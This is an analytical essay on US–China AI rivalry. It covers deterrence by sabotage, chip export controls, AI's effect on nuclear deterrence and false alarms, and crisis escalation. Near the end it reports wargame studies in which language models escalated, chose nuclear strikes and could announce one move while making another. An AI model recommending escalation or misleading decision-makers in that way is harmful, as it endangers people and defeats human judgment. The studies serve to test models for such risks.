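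In "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the main reason to race for superintelligence, the belief that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes the race dangerous. Rivals would have a reason to go to war to prevent that advantage. A hurried developer may also lose control of such a powerful system, and a government that does keep control could use it to escape democratic checks at home. They conclude that the United States and China face a problem of trust, like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

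That argument holds if both governments believe all of it. A leader who expects a decisive advantage, dismisses the risk of losing control, and thinks the rival will back down still has a reason to race. Officials' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter more than their feelings about the other country.

### How close is the race?

In publicly available models, the United States leads China by a few months at most. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

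The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November. It grew over the following month because, by this method, a model falls one day further behind every day until a better one replaces it, not because China slowed down. Moonshot also had a working model before it released the weights, since Willison was already using it through the company's online service on 23 October (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Counting to that date would cut the original gap to 52 days. The testing firm Artificial Analysis then scored the model at 55 on a different index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

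Epoch AI, a research group, finds a somewhat larger average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. Neither figure is strictly a comparison between the United States and China, because some American models are open-weight too. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in Raschka's comparison, and about three months behind Kimi.

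The important unknown is what each side is keeping private. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score long before they release a model, and a government preparing for a decisive lead would have good reason to keep its best system secret. Public scores show that Chinese developers can stay close to American products, but they are much weaker evidence of who would be first to automate AI research.

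### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no great power would let a rival take a decisive lead. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that seeks AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

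Sabotage could begin with spying and go on to covert interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable, so their operators might blame the damage on bad luck. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, followed by physical strikes on them and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Under the proposal, governments would make these steps clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would also put large data centres far from cities and avoid attacking those that only serve consumers.

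The two-state model shows why such a threat might work even if sabotage often fails. Suppose that *r* = 0 and that a careful state can stop a lone racer with probability *q*. Racing alone is then worth 75 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 47.5 from mutual care once *q* exceeds about 37 per cent. The threat can therefore deter a state that thinks failure is fairly likely but not certain. But this calculation assumes that the saboteur attacks only fast projects and that the attack does not lead to war.

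The paper's example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet shows that such attacks are possible, but Iran went on enriching uranium. The paper also notes that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States never attacked it, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so in that case a superpower accepted a large change in a rival's strength.

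Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that has studied nuclear strategy since the 1940s, have been among the main critics. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal and its analogy with nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three restates their objection that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry out the necessary strikes without using nuclear weapons, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run would be hard to believe.

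*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial answer: physical strikes are "likely unnecessary" because spies, insiders and hackers could do enough. It also casts doubt on whether a state could protect itself by moving underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. This answer shifts the dispute from missiles to cyberattacks, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say how well those would work against a laboratory that expected them. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because an attack that the victim mistakes for a technical fault may delay one project but cannot deter the next.

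*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that deterrence is also difficult because rivals cannot reliably see how close each other is to superintelligence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, but a government would have to sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, based on a guess about its progress. A wrong guess could lead the government to attack a harmless project or to wait until sabotage could no longer prevent superintelligence.

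Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be easy at most AI companies, where a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or the office chat software might be enough. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a facility without revealing its secrets. Inspectors would have to monitor computing power well enough to satisfy both governments. If they could, much of the danger would be gone, and the two countries might not need sabotage.

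MAIM is presented both as a description of how states already behave and as a policy, and the wording of its summary has moved between the two. In the version in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, threatened states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April 2025 text, they "threaten to sabotage" such projects "for deterrence". The difference matters because, if the threat works, no data centre is sabotaged.

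*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, describes the dilemma from the other side for American readers. It asks what Washington might reasonably do if Beijing overtook the American laboratories and was close to an AI that could improve itself. Anyone who thinks the United States would be justified in sabotaging that project has to expect Chinese officials to reason the same way about an American one.

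RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous for the United States. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) They propose making the AI industry and its surroundings more resilient, so that an attacker could achieve less. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, under which data centres should stay vulnerable, much as the 1972 treaty against missile defences left both superpowers open to retaliation. Resilience is the better choice if governments are likely to misjudge each other's projects, because a country that can withstand an attack has less reason to strike first. But it does nothing to stop a reckless project that is about to lose control of its AI.

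### Chip controls and accusations of theft

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and strengthened them a year later, as described in its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

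Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule against this, which took effect three days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the rule's terms. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on the bureau's scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

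Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American companies there. The bureau thinks buyers in these countries are more likely to pass chips on to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports on the case that drew the most attention, which involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. The Justice Department is criminally investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China.

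Beijing replied the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), said Washington had stretched the concept of national security and was interfering in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, the two presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen and praised their relationship, but the chip dispute remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

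A dispute over copying had gone much the same way in September. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). *Distillation* means training one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. The agencies said the companies had broken the American firms' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had saved much time and money.

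China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report its argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that Washington was applying a double standard. The ministry, too, promised countermeasures if the United States acted on the accusation. The dispute came just before planned talks between the two governments, as ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and the ministry objected again, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

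Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but these companies may still have used false accounts or broken contracts to do it. If the American charge is right and Chinese companies can copy so much by putting questions to American models, the American lead will shrink for as long as American companies sell access to their best systems. But a developer that depends on copying may fall behind quickly once the leader stops selling access. The gap of about three months therefore does not establish how well China could do on its own.

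American and Chinese officials disagree about who started the cycle. American officials say the controls keep dangerous technology from a military rival, and that each new rule closes a loophole Chinese buyers have found. Chinese officials say that the United States, as the stronger country, moved first and is using security as a pretext to hold back a competitor and monopolise computing power. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects to any talk of a race.

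Jervis's theory of the security dilemma only partly fits the US chip controls. It explains why Washington does not trust a Chinese promise to use chips for civilian purposes, since the same chips can serve the PLA. But a security dilemma arises between states that mainly want to be safe, and the controls have a wider aim. Morrison Foerster describes them as an effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for frontier models with both military and civilian uses. Reassurance can ease fear of attack, but it can do much less when one country wants to keep an economic lead that the other will not accept.

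The controls could still make the race safer if they give American developers a large enough lead to work carefully, as the leader does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the developers would have to give up some of that lead to be careful, and the Pentagon's January strategy treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. The controls may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States would use a large lead in AI to keep China weak. That would lower the value of *r* in Beijing and make it harder for Chinese leaders to choose careful development.

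## AI and nuclear deterrence

A lead in AI would be most useful to a government if it also removed the threat of nuclear retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" for *Foreign Affairs*, discussed this possibility in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They think that even a state with far better AI cannot dominate a nuclear-armed rival as long as nuclear deterrence holds. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia, which can limit what the United States demands by raising the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough, even though the American economy is about 15 times larger.

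AI could weaken strategic stability by helping an attacker find the weapons a rival hides for retaliation. It could also cause errors in nuclear command and control, where officers may have only minutes to judge whether an attack is under way. The first danger makes the second worse, because a government that fears losing its missiles has more reason to fire them as soon as it receives a warning.

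### Finding mobile missiles

States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that computers have undermined the first two methods. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. According to their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Two of the 2017 warheads would destroy a silo 99 per cent of the time if their failures were independent.

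AI has contributed little to that improvement, since silos don't move. It matters more for mobile weapons. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move at night or under cloud cover.

To find these trucks, an attacker would combine several imperfect sources. Optical satellites take detailed pictures but cannot see through cloud. Radar satellites can, and they also work at night, though their images are harder to interpret. Other sensors pick up radio traffic. Engineers can train software to recognise launchers from photographs of military parades and from published details of their size, weight and speed. The software can then check whether separate detections are consistent with each other. A radar echo of the right length is more likely to be a launcher if it comes from a road that can bear the weight,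 an hour's drive from the source of a military radio signal. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already has more data of this kind than its analysts can process.

The launcher may also drive away before a warhead arrives. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. In that time a launcher moving at 30 km/h could reach any point within 15 km, an area of about 700 square kilometres. At 60 km/h the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. Hills and the road network reduce both figures, but doubling the speed still makes the attacker's task much harder. The attacker must either track the launcher until the last moment or fire many warheads at the area where it might be. AI could help the attacker by shrinking that area.

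Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same probability *p* of finding and destroying each one. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | over 99.99% |
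| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

To have an even chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker must find, identify, track and hit each one with an overall success rate of 99.3 per cent. If each of those four steps is 99 per cent reliable, the overall rate is only 96 per cent, and about four launchers survive on average.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If the attacker's method instead has a 99 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and otherwise destroys none, one launcher still survives on average, but the chance that any survive falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. In that 1 per cent of cases, all 100 survive and the attacker faces full retaliation.

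A real attack would fall somewhere in between, because launchers share bases, roads and routines. Russia and China keep them in garrison in peacetime, as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, so a surprise attack could catch most of them together. But an attack could also fail at many sites for the same reason. If a new type of netting fools the recognition software at one site, it will probably fool it at the others. The attacker cannot rehearse against the real targets, so it would have to guess how likely such a failure is.

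Much of the technical work on mobile missiles suggests that the defender has the advantage. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, examined whether a proposed American system of radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 launchers. Li concluded that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed, given the size of the American arsenal, but doubted that the satellites could track them persistently if China took fairly simple countermeasures. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, is more confident that mobile launchers can survive. He argues that other researchers underestimate their survivability by assuming that crews operate them badly, and that simple changes in procedure are enough to protect them today.

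Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that many countermeasures need no advanced technology. A country whose AI is worse than the attacker's can still hang nets over roads or build decoy trucks, and in a war it could destroy some of the satellites. This is the strongest reason to doubt that better AI will expose mobile missiles for long.

The argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AI is weaker if AI improves very quickly, because a defender needs time to notice a new tracking method and respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a large lead could undo the mutual vulnerability that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Winter-Levy does not rule out a short period in which the attacker is ahead, though an attacker would have to trust an untested system enough to risk the country's survival on it. Lalwani asks whether a president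 would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks, because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies mainly listen for them with passive sonar, which picks up sound without revealing the listener's position. Software could combine sonar recordings with measurements of the small disturbances that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field and radar images of faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors.

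David Stupples of City St George's, a London university, argues that submarines will no longer be able to move undetected. Asia Times reports his estimate that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and describes Chinese articles that credit an AI system with cutting a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI counter that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the sounds of enemy submarines. The Australian study *Transparent Oceans?* looks as far ahead as the 2050s and warns in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable".

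The case against oceans becoming transparent rests on physical limits that better software cannot remove. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that searching a large area requires deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If software made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine in one out of 10,000, it would produce 100 false alarms an hour. Operators can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses more real submarines. Longer arrays and longer listening help only up to a point, because sound becomes distorted as it travels through the sea.

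A submarine's movement makes the search harder still. A ship with a perfect sensor will find a stationary object if it sweeps the whole area in parallel lines, but a submarine can move into water that the ship has already searched. In the standard model of random search, the chance of detection is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the area covered divided by the total area. Covering an area equal to the whole gives a 63 per cent chance, and covering three times as much gives 95 per cent. The chance never reaches 100 per cent, and this calculation leaves out false contacts and decoys.

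Stefanick thinks that gains in signal processing are unlikely to make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew detecting the other in time. Climate change may also help submarines. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas shorten the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it covers. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies in this debate and found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, improves detection. Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary and considers it highly unlikely that missile submarines will be threatened in the coming decades.

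Cold War history gives countries with noisy submarines less reason for confidence. Lieber and Press write that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during periods of the Cold War. Winter-Levy agrees that American tracking was better than people usually assume, because Soviet submarines were loud and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even so, the United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which also had submarines in port and missiles on land. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *Correspondence* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines were in danger. They may be right, but their objection does not establish whether Chinese submarines are vulnerable.

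American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. China's stay closer to home, probably in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, where aircraft, ships, mines and fixed sensors can protect them. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's Jin-class missile submarines were easier to detect than Russia's Akula-class attack submarines. Newer Chinese boats are probably quieter. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly confident of finding them in a crisis. Stefanick expects new sensors to help China guard these waters sooner than they help the United States search them. Overall, the evidence suggests that submarines will keep their advantage over efforts to find them for the next two decades, by a wider margin for the United States than for China.

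### Why the danger looks greater from Beijing

China has fewer warheads than the United States and keeps a smaller share of them on submarines. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of each country's warheads would therefore leave China with far fewer than the United States, and China's remaining warheads would have to get past American missile defences.

Pimpale puts those defences at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If ten Chinese missiles survive an attack, each with one warhead and no decoys, and four interceptors are aimed at each, a missile has about a 4 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is about 34 per cent. If 100 missiles survive, the interceptors stop about 24 and the other 76 get through. A modest improvement in finding launchers could therefore greatly weaken China's deterrent if it left only a handful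 of missiles. Missiles can also carry decoys, which would improve China's chances.

The Trump administration also wants much larger missile defences, and in January 2025 the president announced a plan to strengthen them, now known as Golden Dome. Winter-Levy says a system that might block North Korea's arsenal, though not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. AI may help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but a rival can build more decoys cheaply or disguise its missile tests to mislead the software. Chinese planners have to consider what American defences might look like in 2045, because missiles and submarines take so long to build.

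Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to a New York Times review of over 100 Chinese studies, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. Such papers are better evidence of what specialists discuss than of what Xi believes, and specialists sometimes exaggerate a threat to win funding. But the studies fit the way China has built its forces. *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) uses Chinese sources to argue that the country's leaders have sized the arsenal since the 1960s according to whom they saw as the main adversary. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, which many in Washington see instead as a sprint towards parity with the United States.

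Optimists about deterrence reply that even a vulnerable arsenal is enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, a Japanese defence ministry institute, describes their view that a small probability of retaliation can deter an attack. The table of 100 launchers supports them, since few presidents would accept even a 9.5 per cent chance of losing several cities.

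That argument is convincing about whether the United States would attack, but less so about how China will behave. A Chinese planner cannot count on every future American president being so cautious, and may also fear that Washington will press harder in a dispute over Taiwan if it thinks it could limit the damage from a nuclear war. For that planner, building more missiles is a sensible precaution even if the attack never comes, but it also worsens the security dilemma between the two countries. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, describes the nuclear relationship as increasingly shaped by widening gaps in perception, and AI is likely to widen them further because neither side knows what the other's software can find.

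China can also protect its missiles by firing them when its sensors report an incoming attack, before they are hit. This doctrine is called *launch on warning*. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that changes in China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of its shift towards the doctrine than its growing number of warheads. Launch on warning makes a disarming attack less attractive, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

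### AI in nuclear command and control

The American command system alone consists of more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani. Officials have said much more about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons than about where AI is in use. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, is more specific than most. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he named sensing, planning, and command and control among the uses. He also said that AI should preserve human judgment, and that whichever country first makes full and responsible use of it will gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage".

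*Warning* comes from satellites and radars. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American systems already automate part of this work, and AI could improve how they process and verify the data. Correll's "sensing" would cover this work, though he did not name a specific warning system.

*Assessment* means deciding whether the warning is genuine, who fired and what the missiles will hit. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision. That wording allows AI to prepare the information, so the promise could be kept even if a general received a fluent but false summary. A Foreign Affairs essay argues that humans must keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent spoofing and hallucinations, in which a language model makes up facts.

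*Planning* takes place mostly before a crisis. Staff match weapons with targets and prepare options for the president, much as Maven already does for conventional strikes. Correll wants AI used for planning. The risk is that software leaves out a good option or makes a bad one look safe, and researchers have already found reasons for concern when language models play wargames.

*Communication* systems carry orders from leaders to missile crews and submarines. AI could reroute messages around damaged links or detect intruders, but it could also help an enemy break in. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's command system, and also the hardest to assess. He expects separate networks and different software to limit the damage. An attacker also cannot test malware on the real system without risking discovery, and the defender might take the intrusion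 for the start of a nuclear attack. Correll refers to AI in "command and control" generally and does not specify how much of the communications network he means.

*Release* is the final order to fire and the steps crews take to carry it out. The official position is clearest at this stage, since Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, as Lonergan recounts. Automation at this stage predates modern AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Britain solves the same problem with a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which a submarine commander opens if the country appears to have been destroyed.

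The retired Air Force general John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists another function, maintaining and supplying the weapons. Errors there are usually easier to correct than errors in warning or assessment. Governments could therefore agree never to let a machine fire a missile and still leave most of the important questions about AI unanswered. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, and that nuclear states have not held sustained discussions on how each would apply this principle. The UN General Assembly has also voted on the subject.

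### Why most alarms are false

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even an accurate warning system can be wrong nearly every time it reports one. The same problem affects software that looks for a few fighters among thousands of civilians. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks. On a day without an attack, it has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, which amounts to about one false alarm every 27 years. About 99 per cent of its alarms would still be false.

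In a million days, the system would correctly report 0.99 attacks on average and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 0.99 divided by 100.99, or about 1 per cent. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change that chance. Reducing false alarms would change it far more, and so would changing how likely the officers assume an attack to be before the alarm.

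| Assumed daily chance of attack | Chance an alarm is real, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 | With a rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

On these figures, an officer who thinks war is a thousand times more likely than usual should believe an alarm that would almost certainly have been false a month earlier. But that estimate is a guess made under stress. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, when the other side moves its forces in ways the software has rarely had to process.

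A second sensor helps greatly if it fails for different reasons than the first. In the original example, a second alarm on the same day from an independent system with the same error rates would raise the chance that the attack is real from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. If the second system repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the chance would rise to only about 2 per cent. Two AI programs that use the same satellite images, or were trained on the same simulated attacks, might well share errors like this.

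The Soviet Union came close to such a mistake on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were tense.

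Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov added information that the computer did not use. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would look like that. The chance that the alarm is real then falls from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. A person who only rereads the computer's output adds no such information, even if the procedure requires several signatures.

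Petrov's case alone cannot show how often people would correctly judge a warning to be false. He was trained as an engineer, and he thought that colleagues with a purely military education might have reported an attack. His superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so he did not prevent a war single-handedly. *Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over other evidence, could make officers less likely to question warnings as software improves, because they will find it hard to overrule a system within minutes after seeing it be right for years.

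### More time to decide

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes opportunities as well as risks in using AI in the nuclear chain of command. Software that recognised reflected sunlight might have prevented the false alarm Petrov received. In the original example, if AI cut false alarms by a factor of 100, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, and there would be far fewer alarms to judge.

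Faster processing could also give leaders more time. If a president has ten minutes to decide and AI saves five minutes of analysis, the president has fifteen minutes to call advisers, wait for radar data or telephone the other capital. But this helps only if the government uses the extra time for checking. A military that values speed may instead shorten its procedures and expect an answer five minutes sooner. Engineers also have little real data on nuclear attacks for testing the software, so a very low false-alarm rate in simulations may not hold in practice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for such failures.

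The safest way to gain time is to have forces that can survive an attack. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can treat an alarm as probably false, wait to see whether warheads land, and still retaliate if they do. A government that expects to lose most of its missiles risks losing its ability to retaliate if it waits. Better warning systems could reduce false alarms in China, but they could also make launch on warning practical for a country that has traditionally planned to absorb an attack before responding, and so has had much less reason to act on an alarm.

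## How AI could make a crisis escalate

A crisis between the United States and China would probably begin with ships, aircraft or computer networks, long before anyone had to judge a nuclear warning. Whether it escalated would depend on what leaders wanted, what went wrong, and how each side understood the other.

In *intended escalation*, a government knowingly raises the stakes, for example by sinking one warship to make a fleet turn back. *Accidental escalation* results from an event that no one in authority intended, such as a missile hitting the wrong ship. In *inadvertent escalation*, a government acts deliberately without realising that its rival will see the act as crossing a line. For example, American forces might bomb a Chinese radar to protect their aircraft. If the radar also gave warning of nuclear attack, Chinese leaders might conclude that their nuclear missiles would be attacked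 next.

Accidental, deliberate and inadvertent escalation need different remedies. Better testing can prevent a misfire, but it won't stop a leader who wants to escalate. Even a perfectly reliable weapon can cause inadvertent escalation, because the mistake is in one government's understanding of the other. A single crisis can also involve all three kinds. For example, a government harmed by a rival's accident may retaliate on purpose.

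### Where AI comes in

Speed is the most familiar danger. If each side's software can find and strike ships within minutes, a commander who waits for better information risks losing the fleet. Firing first then looks safer, which gives commanders a reason to escalate intentionally. They also have less time to consider how a defensive step will look to the other side, which makes inadvertent escalation more likely.

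Two automated systems can also drive each other to extremes. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the prices passed $23 million before a person stepped in.

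Military systems could behave the same way if they answered each other's moves automatically. Suppose one side always responds with *a* times the force it faces, and the other with *b* times. The exchange grows if *a* × *b* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If both are 1.2, the exchange is nearly nine times as strong after each side has responded six times. Restraint by one side can be enough to stop this. If *a* is 1.5, the exchange still fades as long as *b* is below two-thirds. People who followed the same rules would produce the same spiral, but they might take days and notice what was happening.

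A malfunction can start an exchange of fire that neither side wants. The government whose weapon failed may know that it was an accident, but its rival sees only the damage. An apology does little to reassure the rival, because a government that had attacked on purpose might also call it an accident. AI makes the accident harder to explain if engineers cannot work out why the software chose that target.

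Bad advice from AI could escalate a crisis in a less visible way. If decision-support software tends to recommend force, an officer who trusts it too much may pass on its recommendation as if it were settled. Sam Bresnick of CSET reported in Lawfare in 2024 that Chinese scholars also worry that AI could escalate a conflict.

### Language models as wargame players

Researchers can test a language model for bad advice fairly cheaply by giving it a fictional crisis and recording what it does. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models and three opening situations, with ten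 games for each combination.

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes about 7 per cent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

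The experiment's overall escalation scores are harder to interpret because a violent act adds 28 points and a peaceful one subtracts 2. A country would need 14 peaceful acts to cancel one attack, and the instructions allowed only three actions a day, not counting messages.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with language models by giving the same crisis scenario to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round, the president has used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and a misfire has killed Chinese militia members.

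GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 did so for only ten and GPT-4o for nine. The two newer models let the AI weapon pick targets more often than the experts did, although all three models also chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon. When the researchers had a model write out a team's discussion, the simulated players rarely disagreed. Teams of "strict pacifists" made much the same choices as teams of "aggressive sociopaths". These models were therefore poor substitutes for people, whether or not they were more warlike.

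Games between more capable models have since been far more violent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

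Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be somewhat too high, because it appears to count every choice above a certain point on the scale. The scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above the use of a small nuclear weapon, so the count could include games in which a side only made threats. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing.

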